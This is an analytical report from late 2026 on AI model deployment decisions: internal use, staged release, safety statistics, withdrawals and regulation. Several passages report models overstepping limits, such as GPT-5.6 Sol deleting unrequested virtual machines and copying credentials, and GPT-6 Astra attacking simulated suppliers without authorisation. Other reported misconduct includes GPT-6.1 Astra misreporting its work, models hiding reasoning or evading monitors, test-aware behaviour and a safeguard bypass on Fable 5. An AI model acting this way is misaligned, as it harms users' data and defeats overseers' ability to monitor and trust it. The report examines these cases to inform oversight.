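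OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of such evidence: fixed tests, observation of the model in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Fixed tests are limited because a model may recognise them. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made the models look worse than they were. The tests were still useful for comparing models. But a different model might behave better in tests than in real use, which would be far more dangerous.

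A company can find out whether a model's test results hold in real use only by deploying it, so it makes sense to keep the first internal deployment narrow. A few employees could start with an agent that reads one project's code, and the company could review records of what the agent did before giving it write access or connecting it to Slack.

### Who decides

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. If a model reaches Critical, the framework's highest danger level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development even if it never plans to release the model. Without such a rule, a company could avoid its own safety requirements by keeping a dangerous model for internal use.

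This arrangement has the same weakness as the two managers who share a deadline, because the leaders who approve a model also answer for the delay if they reject it. The board's committee is less exposed to that pressure, but it oversees decisions that others make, so it depends on staff to tell it when something is wrong.

Staff may not always do so. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote to the committee and other oversight bodies. One of the group, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the work on safety cases. The group argues that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. This is their side of a dispute, but a safety case is of little use if the people best able to find its faults are afraid to point them out.

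Outsiders also disagree about what happened to the OpenAI team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported its disbanding in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, but thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that one of the company's safety frameworks contains no binding provisions on internal use.

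Outside assessors could reduce reliance on a company's own judgement. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

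Apollo's task comes closest to a safety case for internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo's team of six will assess over four months. The claims are that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

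OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. They are still clearly better than a review that relies only on a company's own report, because Apollo can examine training data and unreleased models directly.

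### Should the strongest models stay inside?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that staff at both companies were worried about models far more powerful than the public ones. She drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

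The employees were mainly concerned that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for rewards and get past its guardrails, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that sources described tests in which the systems had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Anonymous accounts cannot establish how often this happened, but they do show that dozens of people with direct knowledge were worried enough to risk talking about it.

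Keeping a model internal would prevent a good deal of harm. Criminals could not sign up to use it, and no customer could connect it to a hospital or a power grid. The company could see more of what the model did and could withdraw it without cutting off businesses that depended on it. These are strong reasons to keep a model internal if the main danger is what outsiders might do with it.

Restricting a model to internal use is a much weaker protection against misalignment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company's August risk report supports this. Anthropic judged that the kinds of misalignment it considered most plausible were more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use than through customers' use. Unlike most customers' agents, a model inside the company can work near the parameters, the training code and the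 monitoring software. The committee in the scenario *AI 2027* also has to decide about a model that the company is using for its own research.

Internal use can also harm people outside the company who have no say in it, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the risk to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers.

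An internal-only rule might even increase the danger if it made a company less careful. There would be no public launch to prompt outside testing and published safety reports. The staff could come to depend on the model for their research while outsiders knew little about it. A company that keeps a model to itself should therefore have to meet the same standard of evidence as one that releases it, with more attention to sabotage and theft and less to misuse by customers.

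Anthropic told Axios that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. But delaying a release does not reduce the risk from internal use unless the company also limits what its staff do with the model in the meantime. Anthropic took at least one earlier step of this kind when it delayed the first phase of a recent model's training to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

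A limit on capability itself would cover models that never leave the company. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. This is a good place to start, because much of the case for internal use depends on monitoring. The rule would also apply to competitors, so any one company would lose less by waiting.

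Business Today describes a compromise in which companies would offer the strongest models only through products for business, science or mathematics. Companies could use the same approach internally. Axios reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A company could give such a model a problem in a sealed environment, with no access to the company's code or messages, and check the proof with a separate program, so staff would not need to trust the model's account of its own reasoning. But much of the work companies most want from these models, such as designing experiments or improving the next model, is far harder to check and requires much wider access.

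## What can releasing a model in stages prevent?

Releasing a model in stages can limit the possible harm, reveal faults while few people are exposed to them, and give others time to prepare. How much each helps depends on whether the danger comes from the people using the model or from the model itself.

Releasing a model only to a few vetted users protects well against misuse, but much less against misalignment, because a misaligned model could do harm while working for an honest customer. To limit that harm, a developer also has to expand the model's permissions in stages.

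The users least likely to misuse a model may be the riskiest ones to give it to if the model is misaligned. When Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave early access to companies whose software much of the internet depends on. These companies were very unlikely to use the model for crime, but if it had been misaligned, any flaw it inserted into their code could have reached a vast number of people. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

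A small release is a good way to find faults in the model's own behavior, since these can appear in anyone's ordinary work. It reveals much less about misuse, because trusted partners don't attempt it, so developers have to pay people or use other models to attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes both kinds of check. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks, and ran a preview with selected partners partly to find out whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

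The extra time gained by releasing a model in stages mainly helps against misuse. Software companies can repair flaws before criminals get a model that finds them, and the same repairs would hinder a rogue agent. The delay does not by itself correct a misaligned model, which the developer's own staff may still be using. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily while the public had no access to it.

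### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p in every session, and the sessions are independent. The chance that n sessions all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is more than about 3/n, this chance is below 5%. After n sessions without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.)

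| Sessions without a failure | Failure rate this still allows | Failures at that rate in ten million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but ten thousand sessions without a failure cannot rule out 3,000 failures in ten million public uses.

The number of failures a developer risks depends on how much larger the next stage is. After a stage with no failures, the upper limit is about three failures in another stage of the same size, 30 in one ten times as large and 3,000 in one a thousand times as large. Going from ten thousand sessions to ten million in three tenfold steps is therefore safer than going in one jump, because a fault at the upper limit would appear about 30 times in the first step and the developer could stop there.

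Whether 30 failures are acceptable depends on how bad each one is. Losing 30 files would be a nuisance, but even one failure would be unacceptable if it could put a model permanently beyond anyone's control. Staged release can reveal faults that cause mild deviations, and perhaps signs of something worse, but it can't show by trial that strict loss of control will not happen.

A clean record also means only that nobody noticed a failure. If customers and monitors notice one failure in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate is ten times as high, so ten thousand apparently clean sessions are consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%.

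Sessions also aren't fully independent. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that the GPT-5.6 preview had 20 partners. Suppose each had run 500 sessions without a failure, for a total of 10,000. If the model's failures depend mostly on how a customer has set it up, the 500 sessions from one customer add little to the first few. The developer then has closer to 20 observations than 10,000, and seeing no failures at 20 customers is still consistent with a fault that affects about 14% of all customers.

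### Will later users resemble the earlier ones?

The calculation applies to the next stage only if later users give the model similar tasks and permissions. Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much the tasks matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

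The newer model looked twice as safe in one setting and more than four times as dangerous in the other, and both results can be right. AISI tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of the behaviour. Still, a first stage limited to ordinary programming would have shown only the improvement.

Permissions and settings matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a member of the company's staff authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. In another internal case, it found login credentials in hidden files and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. OpenAI found that actions this severe were rare, but more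 frequent than with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI warns that these results do not directly measure how safe the model is for outside users. It suspects the behaviour comes partly from the model's persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which are widely used inside the company. Customers who use lower settings may therefore see less of it, though those who tell an agent to keep going at all costs may see more.

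Developers can estimate some of these rates before anybody uses the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an old model, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Users never receive the replacement, so the test doesn't expose them to harm.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were most useful where behaviour changed a lot. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. When little changed, assuming that the old rate would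 continue worked about as well.

Williams and colleagues made their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 on how often it would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of this error arose because they imitated the model's tools imperfectly, not because users asked for different things. Without the imitation problem, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

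This is good evidence that one month's chatbot users resemble the next month's. It provides little evidence about what happens when customers first connect a model to their payment systems, because these forecasts didn't cover business accounts or programming agents. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

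### What if the model suspects a test?

The other assumption is that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. Staged release has an advantage over ordinary tests here because the tasks are real. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled conventional tests as tests almost every time.

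Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded or monitored on a set of alignment tests, but it hardly ever did so in replayed conversations. A developer should therefore trust a few weeks of real use, or a good replay, more than a high score on a test the model can recognise.

A model can behave differently when it gets new permissions, even if it never suspected it was being tested. Its record of good behavior covers only the permissions it has had so far, so the developer needs new evidence each time it grants a new kind of permission, even if the number of users stays the same.

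Hidden failures are harder to deal with. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. This does not show that it would do so without instructions, but a clean record from Astra is somewhat weaker evidence than an equally long one from Sol, because monitors could have missed more.

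### Four decisions to hold back a model

The best-known staged release before 2026 was of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. The table compares that release with three decisions from 2026.

| Model | What the developer withheld, and from whom | Main reason | How long | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The larger versions, from almost everyone outside OpenAI | Misuse, such as fake news and spam | Nine months | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
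| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The whole model, from all but about 50 organisations at first | Misuse in cyberattacks | About two months, until Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos | Finding software flaws had become much easier than repairing them |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | All three models, from all but about 20 partners | Misuse in cyberattacks | 13 days | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | The whole model, from all customers | The model's own conduct | No release date | The model overstepped its limits and misreported its work |

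OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest in November. It could not undo any of these releases, because anyone could download the parameters and keep them. In August two outside researchers published their own reconstruction of the largest version, so for the last few months OpenAI was withholding something people could already get elsewhere. The lack of observed misuse does not show whether the staged release worked, because the model may have been too weak to be much use to a criminal.

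Mythos Preview was far more capable. Anthropic reported at launch that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose to withhold the model, though its safety policy did not require this, so that defenders could use it first in a programme called Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organisations to join.

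Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, describes in unusual detail what one stage revealed. The partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. But in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

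The number may also be low because many of the reports were recent, and software companies customarily allow 90 days before they publish a flaw. Anthropic also expected that it had missed some repairs. Even so, the contrast with Mozilla suggests that the extra time most helped organisations with enough staff to use it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier is much more critical. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. That objection is fair. VulnCheck, a security company, later could not reconcile Anthropic's claim of 421 repaired flaws with the public records. The claim could still be true, because developers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

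The evidence on capability is mixed. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results from ExploitGym, the test later involved in the Hugging Face incident. Mythos Preview turned 157 of 898 known flaws into working attacks, and GPT-5.5 turned 120. These tests measure attacking rather than finding flaws, so they don't directly settle Schneier's point. They suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of its competitors, but not by enough for restricting it to keep such skills scarce for long.

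OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the US government's request. It released the models to everyone on 9 July. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models between those dates, so the public has little basis for judging what the 13-day restriction achieved.

OpenAI knew from internal use that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI released the model because the absolute rate was low, and advised people to supervise it during long programming tasks. The preview could not have prevented the model's involvement in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was running the agents involved.

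GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the four that a company held back because of the model's own behavior. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

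Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from quitting too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, and customers pay for that. OpenAI gave up a more useful product, at least for a while, and planned to look for the cause of the problem.

Withholding the model from everyone made more sense here than previewing it with vetted partners, because honest customers would have faced the same misconduct from the model as anyone else. A preview is also less informative when a model misreports its work, because customers will miss some of its failures. A version without tools might have been safe enough to offer, but much of the model's purpose was to complete long tasks with tools.

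Outsiders cannot easily tell what standard OpenAI expects a model to meet before release. The company had released GPT-6 Astra three and a half weeks earlier, despite AISI's finding that the model often attacked simulated targets without authorisation. GPT-6.1 may have been worse in ordinary use, or OpenAI may have become stricter, but Jain's public statement gives no figures that would settle the question. If companies published their acceptable failure rates before testing a model, outsiders could tell whether they kept to them.

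### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

Restricting a model can deprive defenders of tools. OpenAI itself raised this objection when it announced the GPT-5.6 preview. Hugging Face had a related problem in July, when commercial models' safeguards blocked its analysis of the attack and it had to switch to an open-weight model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, who wants defenders to have nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes", without first applying to a closed programme.

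One can take both dangers seriously, as Willison does. Willison wrote in April that restricting Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in July called the Hugging Face incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was harming software security.

The incident is a better argument against crude safeguards than against staged release. Hugging Face was using models that were already on sale, so a wider release would not have solved its problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, for example, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they cause trouble for some legitimate users.

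Approving defenders in advance would help more. Anthropic runs a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a similar one after the attack. But many organisations will not apply until they are under attack, when they cannot wait for an answer. Companies could commit to answering emergency applications within an hour or so. Until they do, it is sensible for defenders to keep an open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face's experience suggests.

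### Who chooses the first users?

Limiting a release to a few users also gives power to whoever chooses them. TechCentral reported that OpenAI shared its partners' details with the authorities but did not publish their names. According to WPXI, the Trump administration approved the partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

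The company releasing the model also may not be the right one to choose who gets early access. It could favour its largest clients or its investors, and the chosen firms could use the model to get ahead of their competitors. A 13-day preview probably gives them only a small advantage, but several months with a much better model could give them a large one.

Keeping the model entirely inside the company would concentrate power even more than releasing it to a small group. The better response to this objection is to publish the criteria for joining, let outsiders apply and set a date on which the restriction ends unless somebody renews it with reasons. A small group has one safety benefit, which is that a developer can watch 20 customers much more closely than 20 million. But fewer independent people can then check what the developer says about the model, as Schneier complained of Mythos.

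### What if rivals release anyway?

Anthropic correctly expected many other companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. On one test of attack skills, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public 93 days after Anthropic announced its restriction on Mythos Preview. The restriction therefore gave defenders about three months, roughly the time customarily allowed for fixing a single flaw before it is made public.

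WPXI also quotes Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, on Anthropic's public model Fable 5, which the company had to take offline in June after a government order. Stamos reviewed an analysis by Amazon and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. If he is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took a tool from honest users and did very little to hinder attackers.

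The objection is strong against restrictions meant to prevent misuse. An attacker needs only one suitable model, so everyone's protection depends largely on the least careful developer. A delay still helps if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities, but its value falls quickly once a comparable model is available without strong safeguards.

It is much weaker when the problem is the model's own conduct. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have deleted customers' files without permission, the company can prevent those deletions by withholding it, whatever its competitors do. Some customers may turn to a rival model that behaves just as badly or worse, which would reduce the benefit.

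### Resilience or restriction?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they are not arguing for complacency. Resilience is attractive because it does not depend on who has which model. Repairing a flaw stops criminals, foreign governments and rogue agents from exploiting it, including agents that run on unrestricted models.

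The experience with Mythos Preview supports them. By May there were too few people to check and repair flaws, and another month of restriction would have achieved little in projects where nobody had time for repairs. Paying maintainers would have helped more. Anthropic has begun to fund such support. It also recommends measures that help even before a flaw is repaired, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping complete records for investigators.

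But resilience takes time to build, and restricting access is one of the few ways to get that time. The 455 reported flaws that maintainers had not yet patched in May would have been more dangerous if every criminal had been able to use Mythos Preview that month. So it makes sense to judge a restriction partly by what people do while it lasts. A developer could publish the number of flaws patched each month and widen access when the remaining ones no longer justify the delay.

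Resilience helps less against a model that misbehaves while doing work its users have asked for. Good backups would let a customer recover files that GPT-6.1 Astra had deleted, and being able to run a service without AI would make it easier to stop using the model. But neither would reveal that the model had reported falsely on its own work. In such a case, developers can prevent more harm by withholding the model, or the permissions it misuses, until they have fixed the fault.

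## Who can stop or withdraw a model, and does it work?

A developer can withdraw a model after release if it controls the computers that run the model. When people use a model through a website or an API (a connection between programs), their requests go to servers that hold the model's parameters. The developer can refuse those requests, and the users have no copy of the model to run instead.

Many businesses use a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, so the developer needs that company to cut them off. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advise developers to require this in their contracts with any partner that holds the model's parameters. Developers also need to know where every copy is running, which is difficult even within one company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI overlooked a version of its withdrawn model for several days.

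Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Hugging Face could rely on GLM-5.2 during its emergency because nobody could switch off a copy on its own machines, but a criminal can rely on an open model for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their proposals. They do see a partial remedy, because most large-scale AI services run on clusters owned by cloud companies, which could identify the customer behind a harmful service and shut the service down. That would hinder a large operation, but not someone with a few machines of their own. Stolen parameters, or a copy that a model has made of itself elsewhere, present the same problem.

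Withdrawal also doesn't undo anything the model has already done. If a developer cuts off only its customers, its own staff may still be using the model.

### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapted their framework from how computer security teams respond to incidents. A developer can block certain users or admit only approved ones. It can also reduce the number of requests the model answers, remove features such as web browsing, forbid risky uses or, as a last resort, shut the model down completely.

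The right measure depends on the danger. Blocking a criminal's account doesn't stop a model from deleting honest customers' files, whereas removing the model's ability to delete files would help in both cases. A usage limit slows the damage while people investigate, though it doesn't prevent any particular harmful act.

In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes it practical for users to build autonomous agents. Some of these agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for several months while it tracks down the culprits, exempting only approved customers with critical work, such as emergency services.

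In another, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. At first, about 15% of its answers are unrelated to users' questions, and this rises to about 30% over the next hour. Users see only about a tenth of these unrelated answers directly, but an automatic rule suspends most access once customers mark more than 3% of all answers as unsatisfactory. The problem continues for the essential customers who still have access. The company's executives are asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down under authority agreed beforehand.

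The company in this story refuses to bring back an older model until it knows whether that model has the same fault. This is sensible, but it conflicts with another recommendation from O'Brien and colleagues, to offer customers an older model as a backup. A backup from the same family may be unusable when it is needed, so a hospital or a power company also needs a backup that doesn't depend on that family of models.

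These cases illustrate the framework but do not test it. Their most useful feature is that people decide what triggers a response, and who has the authority to act, before anything goes wrong. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether to stop the ExploitGym run. A rule that any unauthorised administrator access stops a run would have left them much less to decide.

### How dependence raises the price of stopping

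Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few people relied on either by then, and they expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models that other businesses have built into their products.

Suppose a warning is correct with probability p. Ignoring a correct warning would cause harm H, and stopping the model costs C. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

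p × H > C, or p > C / H.

As an invented example, if a model would cause $1 billion in harm and stopping it would cost $10 million, a 1% chance that the warning is correct justifies a shutdown. If customers come to depend on the model and stopping it now costs $200 million, the chance has to exceed 20%. A company that would pay for only a quarter of the harm but the full cost of stopping may wait until the chance reaches 80%, because stopping the model before then would lose it money on average.

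Backups lower both thresholds. If they cut the cost of stopping to $50 million, stopping would be worthwhile for society at a 5% chance and for the company at 20%. O'Brien and colleagues recommend requiring customers in critical fields to maintain backups. They also want contracts to exempt emergency withdrawals from guarantees of continuous service, because a developer that owes compensation for every hour offline has a reason to restore a dangerous model too soon. Neither measure removes a developer's fear of permanently losing customers to a competitor.

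### Eighteen days of export controls

The US government forced a withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected security partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

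Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the government. On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

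O'Brien and colleagues would class what the letter called for as a restriction on users. Anthropic could not apply this restriction because it had no reliable way to check nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that customers sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. So Anthropic turned both models off for every customer, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. The same day, the company asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in all regions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

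The models came back in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, approved Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. DW reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

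The two sides disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass exposed some software flaws and, in one case, produced code to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every one it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the security expert Alex Stamos also found no risk beyond those of other public models.

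Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. If Anthropic's tests are right, the public gained very little from the filter, because an attacker could get the same help from another model.

### How well did the shutdown work?

Anthropic and its largest cloud partner cut off a new model worldwide within hours. Restoring it took much longer because Anthropic had to build the filter and satisfy the government.

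The withdrawal was an easy test in other respects. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers had probably built much that depended on it. Anthropic's older models still worked, and Amazon suggested Claude Opus 4.8 as an alternative in its notice to customers, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Withdrawing a model that had been running customer services for a year would have been far more disruptive. The model also did not resist, so we can't tell from this episode whether people could shut down a system that tried to stay online.

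Even so, the shutdown alarmed businesses abroad. In CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Nadia Kadhim of the research organisation Aithos warned that European hospitals, banks and energy companies could lose necessary services without notice or a right of appeal. Customers who heed this warning may arrange backups, which would make future withdrawals less disruptive. They may also switch to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

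More than 100 security leaders and experts urged the government not to block Fable 5, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. A supporter of their letter argued that defenders need the most capable models to find flaws before attackers do. That is a good objection to taking Fable 5 from everyone, but a weaker one for Mythos 5, which most defenders could not use anyway, as Zack Korman, a critic of the letter, observed. Another critic, Davi Ottenheimer, also opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat.

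The order did little about loss of control, because it restricted who could use the models. Anthropic employees who were US citizens or permanent residents could still work with them, and the order did not limit what the models could access inside the company. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### A power on uncertain legal ground

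In June, the Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein describes the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the parameters stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, although the letter itself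 applied to foreigners from every country.

The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers and so extract some of the technology. It could also argue that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon is itself controlled information. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible at first sight. But in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

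A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. Lifting the controls did not settle whether the department had the power to impose them. A developer that receives another such letter will probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did, so the power works in practice for now. But it is a poor basis for responding to emergencies, because officials can use it without published standards. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set those standards. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

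### Who may decide, and who must

Other measures cover review before release, reporting and emergency shutdowns. The table lists how they stood in December 2026.

| Measure | What it applies to | Before internal use or release | Who can order a halt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | "Covered frontier models", with a focus on cyber abilities | Developers may offer the government early access | Nobody, under this order | In force; review is voluntary |
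| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework, a report at release, and summaries of internal-use risks for the state | No state official | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same amount of computation, at a cost above $100 million | Largely the same as in California | No state official | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
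| Illinois's SB 315 | The same amount of computation as in California | Largely the same, plus yearly outside audits | No state official | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | A full risk assessment before release, with lighter tests along the way | The European Commission | The act is binding, the code voluntary; the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 |
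| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing power, from companies that sell access to them | A working means to restrict or shut down the system | The US secretary of homeland security | A bill, not law |

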